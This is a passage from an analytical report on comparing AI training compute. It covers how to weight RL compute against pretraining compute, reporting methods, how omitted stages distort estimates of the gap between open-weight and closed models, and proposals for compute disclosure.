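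There is also evidence that models improved at a fixed token budget after the first reasoning models. By Ord's own reading of OpenAI's charts, o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 does the same relative to o3. Some of GPT-5's improvement may have come from changes other than RL. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes RL with a penalty for long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and finally improved again by lengthening its answers. Meta doesn't report the compute behind these changes, so they can't be converted into a weight.

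### Information per FLOP

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord also argues that RL is a very inefficient way to learn. In pretraining, the model learns from every token by comparing its prediction with the actual next token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict most of that information, which leaves about 3 bits to learn from each token.

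In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most 1 bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pretraining. An agent that writes a million tokens before it gets a score receives 3 million times less per token than in pretraining. The score carries the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate, it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% only 0.08. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that RL is also inefficient because generating a token takes more chip time than reading one.

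R1-Zero's capability gains show that bits per FLOP is not a usable weight. The model's first 8,000 RL steps used about 4.1 million rollouts, so the scores contained at most 4.1 million bits, or half a megabyte. Over the whole run, RL supplied roughly 30,000 times less information per FLOP than V3's pretraining. Yet it raised the AIME score by 61 points with well under 1% of the pretraining compute.

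Ord acknowledges that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of the information in web text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Ord also notes that a developer can give partial credit, which provides more than 1 bit per rollout. Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth, whereas pretraining teaches a little about everything. If that's right, RL compute should get a high weight for the skills a developer trains and a low weight for other skills.

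The evidence on that prediction is mixed. Scores improved on most of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, and Meta reports steady gains on tasks that weren't part of its training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. RL can therefore have a negative weight on some tasks, and the sign may depend on the base model.

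### How the value of RL changes with its amount

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's charts to estimate the returns to more RL. In the chart for o1, 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown for RL, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The o3 chart shows a similar rise, from 26% to 88%, over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

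To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that 100 times as much training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference compute. By this reasoning, it would take a million times as much RL compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the increase between successive numbered GPT models up to GPT-4. A tenfold increase in RL compute would then match only about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute.

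This sounds like the opposite of Epoch AI's conclusion, but the two are compatible. Ord's rule is about multiplying RL compute, and multiplying a small amount takes few FLOP. If *P* is pretraining compute and *R* is RL compute, the rule makes a model's pretraining-equivalent compute proportional to *P* × *R*^(1/3). The value of one more FLOP of RL, relative to one more FLOP of pretraining, is then

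marginal weight = *P* / (3*R*).

The weight is high when RL is a small share of pretraining and falls below 1 once the share passes a third. If later methods have doubled the return on each tenfold increase in RL, the exponent becomes 2/3 and every weight doubles:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Marginal weight under Ord's rule | Marginal weight with twice the return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 67 |
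| 10% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 33% | 1 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 200% | 0.17 | 0.33 |

How much a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the training total also depends on RL's starting share. The increase adds little when that share is small, as with o1 and o3. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, as it may have for Grok 4, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

The rule rests on little data. It combines slopes read from OpenAI's charts with estimates from other settings, including a study of board games. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient in 2024, when it was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI cites a newer training recipe, ScaleRL, whose score rose more than twice as steeply with compute as that of GRPO, the method behind R1. That result came from a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

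ScaleRL comes from the largest published study of the question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They found that the score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

score = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

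Here *C* is RL compute, *R*₀ is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

On such a curve, the gain from each additional FLOP rises and then falls. When *B* is 2, about what the researchers measured for their recipe, the model has made 20% of its total gain at half of *C*mid, 50% at *C*mid and 80% at twice *C*mid. Doubling compute from four to eight times *C*mid adds only about 4 percentage points, so a developer at that point would do better to change something else.

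The ceiling varies by model and method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% in one test just by using more precise numbers in the model's last layer. Allowing longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of RL compute and get very different results.

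Studies from 2026 support the general shape but not a universal formula. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were often almost identical. When they continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included coding problems levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which used the game environment Craftax instead of language models, found no single logarithmic law that held throughout training, and its authors doubt that such laws exist for every environment.

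How a developer divides its RL compute also matters. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) holds the total roughly fixed and varies the split among model size, rollouts, updates and scoring.

### When equal weights would be right

The chess study described earlier, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran RL from many pretrained checkpoints and found that the score after RL depends on how well the model predicted moves after pretraining and on the amount of RL. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised the score more when the model had been pretrained on more data. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. The value of a FLOP of RL therefore depends on the base model.

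The chess study also estimated the best split of a fixed compute budget. RL's share of the total rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Ignoring fine-tuning, that is 25% to 39% of pretraining compute. At the best split, moving a FLOP between pretraining and RL makes no difference, so the marginal weight is 1. Ord's rule puts that point at 33%, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the chess models used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of frontier models.

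The plain sum would be easier to defend if a FLOP of RL cost the same as a FLOP of pretraining, because a developer who divided compute well should then get about as much from the last FLOP of each. But developers pay for chip time, and RL usually gets fewer FLOP out of each chip-hour. If RL's utilisation is a fifth of pretraining's, a FLOP of RL costs five times as much, and a developer minimising cost would stop adding RL when one more FLOP of it was still worth five FLOP of pretraining. Under Ord's rule, that happens when RL reaches about 7% of pretraining compute.

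The best split also depends on the goal. The chess results above are for solving a puzzle in one attempt. When the models had 16 attempts and needed only one success, RL helped the larger ones very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. Meta reports steady gains from RL on both measures for Muse Spark, though the problems came from the model's training data.

### Three ways to report the total

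Someone comparing models can add the FLOP from pretraining and RL, report them in separate columns, or convert RL into the amount of pretraining that would have had the same effect. Suppose model A used 60 units of compute for pretraining and 6 for RL, while model B used 25 and 50. For the conversion, assume that 6 units of RL have the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining and that further RL follows Ord's rule. The tenfold figure affects the size of the converted totals but not the ratio between them.

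| Method | Model A | Model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66 | 75 | B ahead by 14% |
| Separate columns | 60 and 6 | 25 and 50 | A has 2.4 times the pretraining, B 8.3 times the RL |
| Conversion, Ord's rule | 600 | 507 | A ahead by 18% |
| Conversion, twice the return on RL | 600 | 1,028 | B ahead by 71% |
| Conversion, for a task that RL doesn't help | 60 | 25 | A ahead by 140% |

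The plain sum is right for questions about how much arithmetic a developer did, including whether a model has passed a legal threshold. It needs no assumptions about the value of RL, and anyone can check it against the underlying figures. But B's 14% lead is weak evidence about which model is more capable.

Conversion comes closest to answering that question, but the result can change with the benchmark or the assumed return on RL, as it does here. Model A's 600 units also can't be compared with a threshold or a chip budget, because a converted figure isn't an amount of compute that anyone used. There may not even be enough text in the world to pretrain a model at the scale a large conversion implies.

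Separate columns are the best default for comparing models, with the plain sum beside them. They keep the information that both other methods need, and a reader can see at once whether the weight matters. If one model has more of both kinds of compute, it stays ahead at any positive weight, and only the size of its lead changes. If each model leads in one column, the comparer can calculate the weight at which they tie. For A and B, that is

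(60 − 25) / (50 − 6) ≈ 0.8,

so B is ahead if a FLOP of RL is worth more than 0.8 FLOP of pretraining on average. A single weight is only a rough test when the RL shares differ this much. Under Ord's rule, one more FLOP of RL would be worth 3.3 FLOP of pretraining for A but only 0.17 for B.

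## How the omissions change the estimated gap between open-weight and closed models

Leaving RL, synthetic data or experiments out of a compute count distorts the ratio between two developers' totals only if they used different amounts of uncounted compute per FLOP of pretraining. If those amounts are the same, the ratio between the totals equals the ratio between the pretraining figures. Otherwise, comparing pretraining alone can make the gap look too small or too large.

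### The size of the error

A model's omitted share is its uncounted compute divided by its pretraining compute. Let *a* be the closed model's omitted share and *b* the open-weight model's. Their totals are then (1 + *a*) and (1 + *b*) times their pretraining compute, so

true gap = pretraining gap × (1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*),

where a gap is the closed model's compute divided by the open-weight model's.

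Suppose the closed developer used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, while the open developer's RL compute was a tenth of its pretraining compute. Including RL multiplies the pretraining gap by 2 / 1.1, or about 1.8, so a fivefold gap becomes about ninefold. If the two shares were swapped, the factor would be 0.55 and the fivefold gap would shrink to less than threefold.

Analysts often express a gap as a lag, which is the time that frontier training compute takes to grow by the same factor. If frontier compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

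lag in years = ln(gap) / ln(*g*),

and the omissions change the lag by

ln[(1 + *a*) / (1 + *b*)] / ln(*g*) years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts *g* at 5. At that rate, a factor of 1.8 is worth about 4.5 months.

| Closed model's omitted share | Open-weight model's omitted share | Correction factor | Change in lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 | None |
| 50% | 10% | 1.36 | 2.3 months longer |
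| 100% | 10% | 1.82 | 4.5 months longer |
| 200% | 10% | 2.73 | 7.5 months longer |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | None |
| 10% | 100% | 0.55 | 4.5 months shorter |

The change in months doesn't depend on the pretraining gap, so it matters most when that gap is small. A tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 17 months, and adding or subtracting 4.5 months still leaves the closed model far ahead. A 1.5-fold gap corresponds to a lag of three months, and the change in the last row of the table would put the open-weight model ahead.

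A closed developer can do much more RL than an open one even if RL is a smaller share of its total compute. Suppose the closed developer uses 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for RL, while the open developer uses 3.3 × 10^24 for each. The closed developer does about six times as much RL, but counting RL reduces its overall compute lead from about 30 times to about 18 times. Omissions make the gap look too small only if the closed developer's lead in uncounted compute is proportionally larger than its lead in pretraining.

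### The growth rate

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for *g*, so the 4.5 months could be anywhere from 4.0 to 5.2. This uncertainty is small compared with that about RL.

The same compute ratio will correspond to more months if growth slows. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will probably reach nine months around 2027, after which extending them further makes little economic sense. Without that source of growth, *g* would fall to about 3.6 and the 4.5 months would become 5.6. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but Epoch AI also points out that Anthropic and OpenAI can't keep adding compute faster than the world as a whole indefinitely. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a factor of 1.8 corresponds to almost eight months. These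 slower rates apply to lags that extend into the future, so the historical rate is still the right one for a lag that covers 2024 to 2026.

The growth rate used to convert a compute gap into a time lag should also cover the same training stages as the gap. If frontier developers went from almost no RL to as much RL as pretraining in two years, the annual growth factor for their total compute was 41% higher than for pretraining compute alone. If pretraining compute grew fivefold a year, total compute would have grown about sevenfold a year, and a tenfold gap in total compute would be a lag of 14 months instead of 17.

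### The gap between companies

The formula also works for whole companies if final training runs replace pretraining and all other R&D compute is treated as the omitted part. The correction factor is then the open developer's final-run share of R&D compute divided by the closed developer's. The table uses final-run shares from Denain and Wu of 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

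| Comparison | Gap in final runs | Gap in all R&D compute | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MiniMax | 15 | 35 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI and Z.ai | 18 | 23 | 1.3 |

Both factors are above 1, so comparing only the final runs understates OpenAI's lead in spending. Spending growth is a better basis than training-compute growth for converting the factors into months. By You's estimate, OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, which makes the corrections about nine months for MiniMax and three for Z.ai.

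However, OpenAI's figures cover 2024, while MiniMax's year starts nine months later and Z.ai's starts six months later. If OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from $5 billion in 2024 to the projected $9 billion in 2025 and was constant within each year, it was about $8 billion during MiniMax's period and $7 billion during Z.ai's. The gap in R&D compute would then be 57 instead of 35 for MiniMax, and 32 instead of 23 for Z.ai. There is no matching estimate of OpenAI's final runs for those periods. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the gap in final runs may have grown less than the gap in R&D compute, or shrunk.

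MiniMax's factor of 2.4 also depends on its Hailuo video models. Without them, Denain and Wu put MiniMax's final-run share at 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The correction factor is then 1.3, and it could range from 0.7 to 2.4 even if OpenAI's share is exactly right. Because 12.2% is a lower bound, these factors are somewhat too low, but MiniMax's language models may still have needed more experiments, relative to their final runs, than OpenAI's models did.

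Measuring in dollars instead of FLOP matters less here than it does for a single company, because the difference affects both sides of the comparison and mostly cancels. If final runs have 30% utilisation and other R&D has 15% at all three companies, the factors in FLOP are 2.1 for MiniMax and 1.25 for Z.ai.

### Which way the omissions point

The disclosed RL shares suggest that counting only pretraining makes the gap look too small. Grok 4's RL took about as much compute as its pretraining, if xAI drew its slide to scale. All of DeepSeek-R1's post-training, including the work on R1-Zero, used about 0.6% as much compute as its pretraining. Correcting for those two shares multiplies the estimated compute gap by almost 2, which adds about five months.

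But this difference may reflect release dates more than openness. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 six months later, after developers had begun to scale up RL. DeepSeek-V4, from 2026, may have a much larger omitted share than R1, because each of its specialist models went through RL. Epoch AI lists 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version released four months later. If the extra 40% is later training on the same base model, the omitted shares of open-weight models were already rising in 2025.

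Closed developers may have a lasting advantage in RL on users' feedback. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that progress now depends more on access to real tasks, such as the work people do with coding agents like Claude Code and Codex. Closed developers run those products and could train directly on feedback from their users. A customer's session would then also serve as a rollout, but the company might record its compute as serving customers, in which case even a complete count of training compute would leave it out.

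Followers may need fewer experiments, which would also increase the closed developer's omitted share. Anson Ho's April 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives two examples of fast copying. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team with limited public information took less than seven months to build a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and scored 80% on a test where DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Ho estimates that the team's model used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

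Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Leading companies also learn from open models and published research, and they hire from other companies. A follower that learns of a new method on the day of a release still needs months to train its own model. The spending figures support Ho's doubts, since MiniMax and Z.ai both spend several times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs.

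Training on another company's output changes the compute gap only a little, as the estimate for MiniMax's use of Claude suggests, but it may improve a model's ability a lot. The smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output reached scores on GPQA Diamond that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and scores on MATH that would have taken at least a hundred times as much. Smaller models benefit less, as the AIME scores show. R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 72.6%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one 28.9%. Ho guesses that copied output narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

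A small base model can reverse the direction of the error, because the same amount of RL is larger relative to a smaller pretraining run. Composer 2.5, a closed model, is the extreme case. Epoch AI lists its base, Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that figure covers the same work as the 15% of compute that Cursor attributes to the base, Composer 2.5 took about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. An open-weight developer could train a model the same way, and a count of pretraining would then miss most of its compute.

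The omitted share of compute was probably larger for closed models than for open-weight models in 2025, both for RL and for experiments. The evidence is too thin to support a standard correction, and for 2026 models it's unclear which group has the larger omitted share because neither group's developers disclose enough.

### R1 and o1

Ho's essay compares R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP with a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1, a tenfold gap. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that post-training took relatively little compute. The R1 figure includes Epoch AI's early estimate of RL compute, about a fifth of the pretraining compute. So the comparison allows for RL compute in the open-weight model but hardly any in the closed one.

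DeepSeek's later disclosures lower R1's estimated total to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which widens the gap to a factor of 12. If o1's extra training took 30% as much compute as its base model, the top of Epoch AI's range for the o-series, the gap grows to a factor of 16. Together, the two corrections add about three months to a 17-month lag.

For this pair, the uncertainty about GPT-4o's compute is larger than the uncertainty about how much RL OpenAI did. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the pretraining gap is between 3-fold and 15-fold, and that fivefold range corresponds to a full year of lag.

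A lag in compute is also different from a lag in capability. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model and had similar benchmark scores. By Epoch AI's measure, open-weight models trailed closed ones in capability by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026.

### Changes in the gap over time

Ho finds that the training compute gaps between American and Chinese models and between closed and open models have both grown, though not dramatically. Ho would have preferred to compare companies' total compute budgets but found too little data, and guesses that the gap in those budgets has stayed about the same.

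Omissions can distort a trend as well as a single comparison. Suppose the pretraining gap between closed and open models grows from 8x to 10x in a year. If omitted compute rises from 10% to 100% of pretraining compute for closed models, and from 5% to 10% for open models, the true gap more than doubles, from 8.4x to 18x. If it instead rises from 10% to 30% for closed models, and from zero to 100% for open models, the true gap shrinks from 8.8x to 6.5x. A modest trend in the pretraining gap is therefore weak evidence about the trend in the total compute gap when RL was growing quickly.

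The choice of models also affects the estimated gap. Ho points out that the best models aren't always the ones with the most compute, and suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size. Picking the closed model with the most compute, rather than the most capable one, therefore gives a larger gap.

Lambert was surprised that the best closed models didn't pull further ahead in the second half of 2025 and early 2026, given how much more compute their developers had for training and research. This could mean that the gap in useful compute was smaller than it looked, that followers gained a lot from copying, or that benchmarks don't measure part of the closed models' lead. Lambert thinks closed models are more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, so benchmark results alone can't show how much the uncounted compute helped.

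### Comparing a token count with a hardware estimate

The most common error is to use a token-based compute figure for one model and a hardware-based figure for the other. For DeepSeek-V3, an estimate from chip-hours at typical utilisation is 1.3 to 2.2 times the token-based figure. If a closed developer trained an exact copy of V3 and disclosed only chip-hours, V3 would appear to lag the copy by two to six months.

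This error comes from utilisation alone, so it would remain even if both figures covered the same stages. A wrong guess about the number format has a similar effect. The H800's peak speed is about 1.5 times as high in 8-bit format as in 16-bit, a difference equivalent to about three months of lag.

Hardware estimates also tend to cover more stages than operation counts do. Epoch AI lists 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 52-fold gap. But the V4-Pro figure exactly matches the operation count for pretraining alone, while the Grok 4 figure covers the whole training run. If half of Grok 4's FLOP went to RL, the pretraining gap would be 26-fold. If V4-Pro's post-training took 20% as much compute as its pretraining, the gap in total compute would be 43-fold.

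Grok 4's listed figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP may also be too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours would yield that much only if the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, or 28% of their 8-bit peak. If xAI used a 16-bit format and divided the hours equally between pretraining at 40% utilisation and RL at 10%, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the gap would fall from 52-fold to 23-fold.

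Figures for open-weight models in the same list don't always cover the same training stages either. Z.ai's GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, released between August and December 2025, are all listed at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the figures leave out any training Z.ai added between versions. Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, has a higher figure than Kimi K2. Someone who compared GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking with a closed model would unknowingly be counting different training stages for the two open models.

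### Compute inferred from benchmark scores

Epoch AI derives some of its compute figures from curves fitted to benchmark scores. Using these figures to compare open-weight and closed models can lead to circular reasoning, because a closed model gets a high compute figure for scoring well, and the analyst may then explain the good score by the high compute.

RL makes the problem worse. On GPQA Diamond, o1-high had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9, although the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. An analyst who inferred o1's compute from that score would overestimate it about eightfold and add more than 15 months to its lead over an open-weight model whose compute was estimated from a token count. Inferring both models' compute from scores would make the error more even between them, but the result would measure the gap in benchmark performance, expressed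 in FLOP.

Epoch AI tries to limit such errors by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models that were at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This doesn't help when a new method changes how much ability a developer gets per FLOP, as RL did. Epoch AI's database records the estimation method, so anyone comparing models can filter out estimates made this way before calculating the gap.

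### Proposals for standard disclosures

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks. Their aim is to let outsiders verify a slowdown in AI development, but much of the same information would help with comparisons. The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours, with details such as the type of chip, the period, the person or account responsible, and the code and data used.
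2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, estimates how much compute sat idle, and sorts the rest by whether it helps to make models more capable.
3. It publishes the totals with its method, its chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of a random sample of projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

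Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried. They suggest publishing the figures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or under a law with serious penalties.

The published totals wouldn't be enough to calculate what share of compute was omitted. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities R&D takes 64% of a company's compute, a single figure that covers pretraining, RL, data generation and experiments for every model. Their definitions also count RL rollouts as internal inference, together with evaluations and coding agents. Still, a company that kept the proposed logs could add up the hours for each release and stage. The example also lists a separate 2% for customer use that later feeds into training, which would show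 how much compute goes into learning from customers' sessions.

The most useful addition for comparing models would be a short table published with each release, giving chip-hours and FLOP for pretraining, RL rollouts, RL updates and synthetic data. Both open-weight and closed developers would have to publish it, because estimating the gap requires figures from each. Rules that cover only companies at the frontier might leave out some open-weight developers.

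Outside evaluators could check figures that a company won't publish. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, and expects them to monitor measures such as compute allocation. But the public may see little of what they find. METR, which evaluates AI models and developers, reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". RL compute figures could well count as such information. Even then, an evaluator might be able to confirm that a model's RL share of compute lies within a stated range, which would be enough to make a comparison more precise.

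### Reporting a comparison

Until developers disclose more, a comparison has to include ranges for the missing parts. A comparer can report one in four steps:

1. State which stages the comparison covers, and use that boundary for both models and, if possible, for the growth rate.
2. Give a low and a high value for each missing part, with the reason for each.
3. Combine the ranges into a range for the gap and, if needed, for the lag.
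4. Say which conclusions hold across the whole range.

The comparison below is between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it counts only the compute used in the final training run. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but Epoch AI's list has no compute figure for newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The range for GPT-5's pretraining assumes that its base model is GPT-4o, as SemiAnalysis claims. The range for V4-Pro's post-training is a judgement. It runs from 5% of pretraining compute, which is roughly what a trillion tokens of distillation would take, to 100%, which would match the ratio for Grok 4.

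| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pretraining | 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 |
| 1 + GPT-5's omitted share | 1.1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 + V4-Pro's omitted share | 1.05 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| V4-Pro pretraining | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Same | Same | 1 |

The midpoints give a gap of a factor of 2.9. Combining the extremes gives a range of 0.6 to 15, but this assumes that every input is as far off as it can be and that all the errors push the gap the same way. If the errors are independent, it's more realistic to square the logarithm of each uncertainty factor, add the squares and take the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined factor. That factor is about 2.7, so the range is 1.1 to 7.9. At fivefold annual growth, the gap is a lag of about eight months, with a range from almost nothing to 15 months.

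These figures in months reflect only the difference in compute. V4-Pro also came out more than eight months after GPT-5, so anyone estimating how far behind DeepSeek was in April 2026 should add that time.

Some errors affect both models in the same way. If both estimates come from chip-hours and assume utilisation that is too high by the same factor, the error cancels in the ratio. A simulation should then use the same random draw for both models, as Denain and Wu did for models from the same company.

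The combined range supports the conclusion that GPT-5 took more compute than V4-Pro, but only just, and the worst case does not. The combined range doesn't support the claim that GPT-5 took at least three times as much. Even at the extremes, the estimated ratio is below 20. About two-thirds of the uncertainty, measured by the squared logarithms, comes from GPT-5's pretraining compute, and the other third comes from the two omitted shares.

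Epoch AI's confidence labels would give a much wider range. It marks the GPT-5 estimate "speculative", meaning a 90% interval of a factor of 31 in either direction, and the V4-Pro estimate "likely", meaning a factor of 10. Dividing Epoch AI's two figures gives a gap of 6.8, and combining the two intervals gives a range from 0.1 to about 400. But each label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so it can overstate the uncertainty about compute. V4-Pro's parameter and token counts are published, so a factor of 10 is far too wide for its pretraining compute.

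Some firm conclusions about the gap can be reached without estimating the omitted compute. Any Claude model under Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP used at most about ten times the compute of DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining, and counting V4-Pro's post-training can only lower that maximum.
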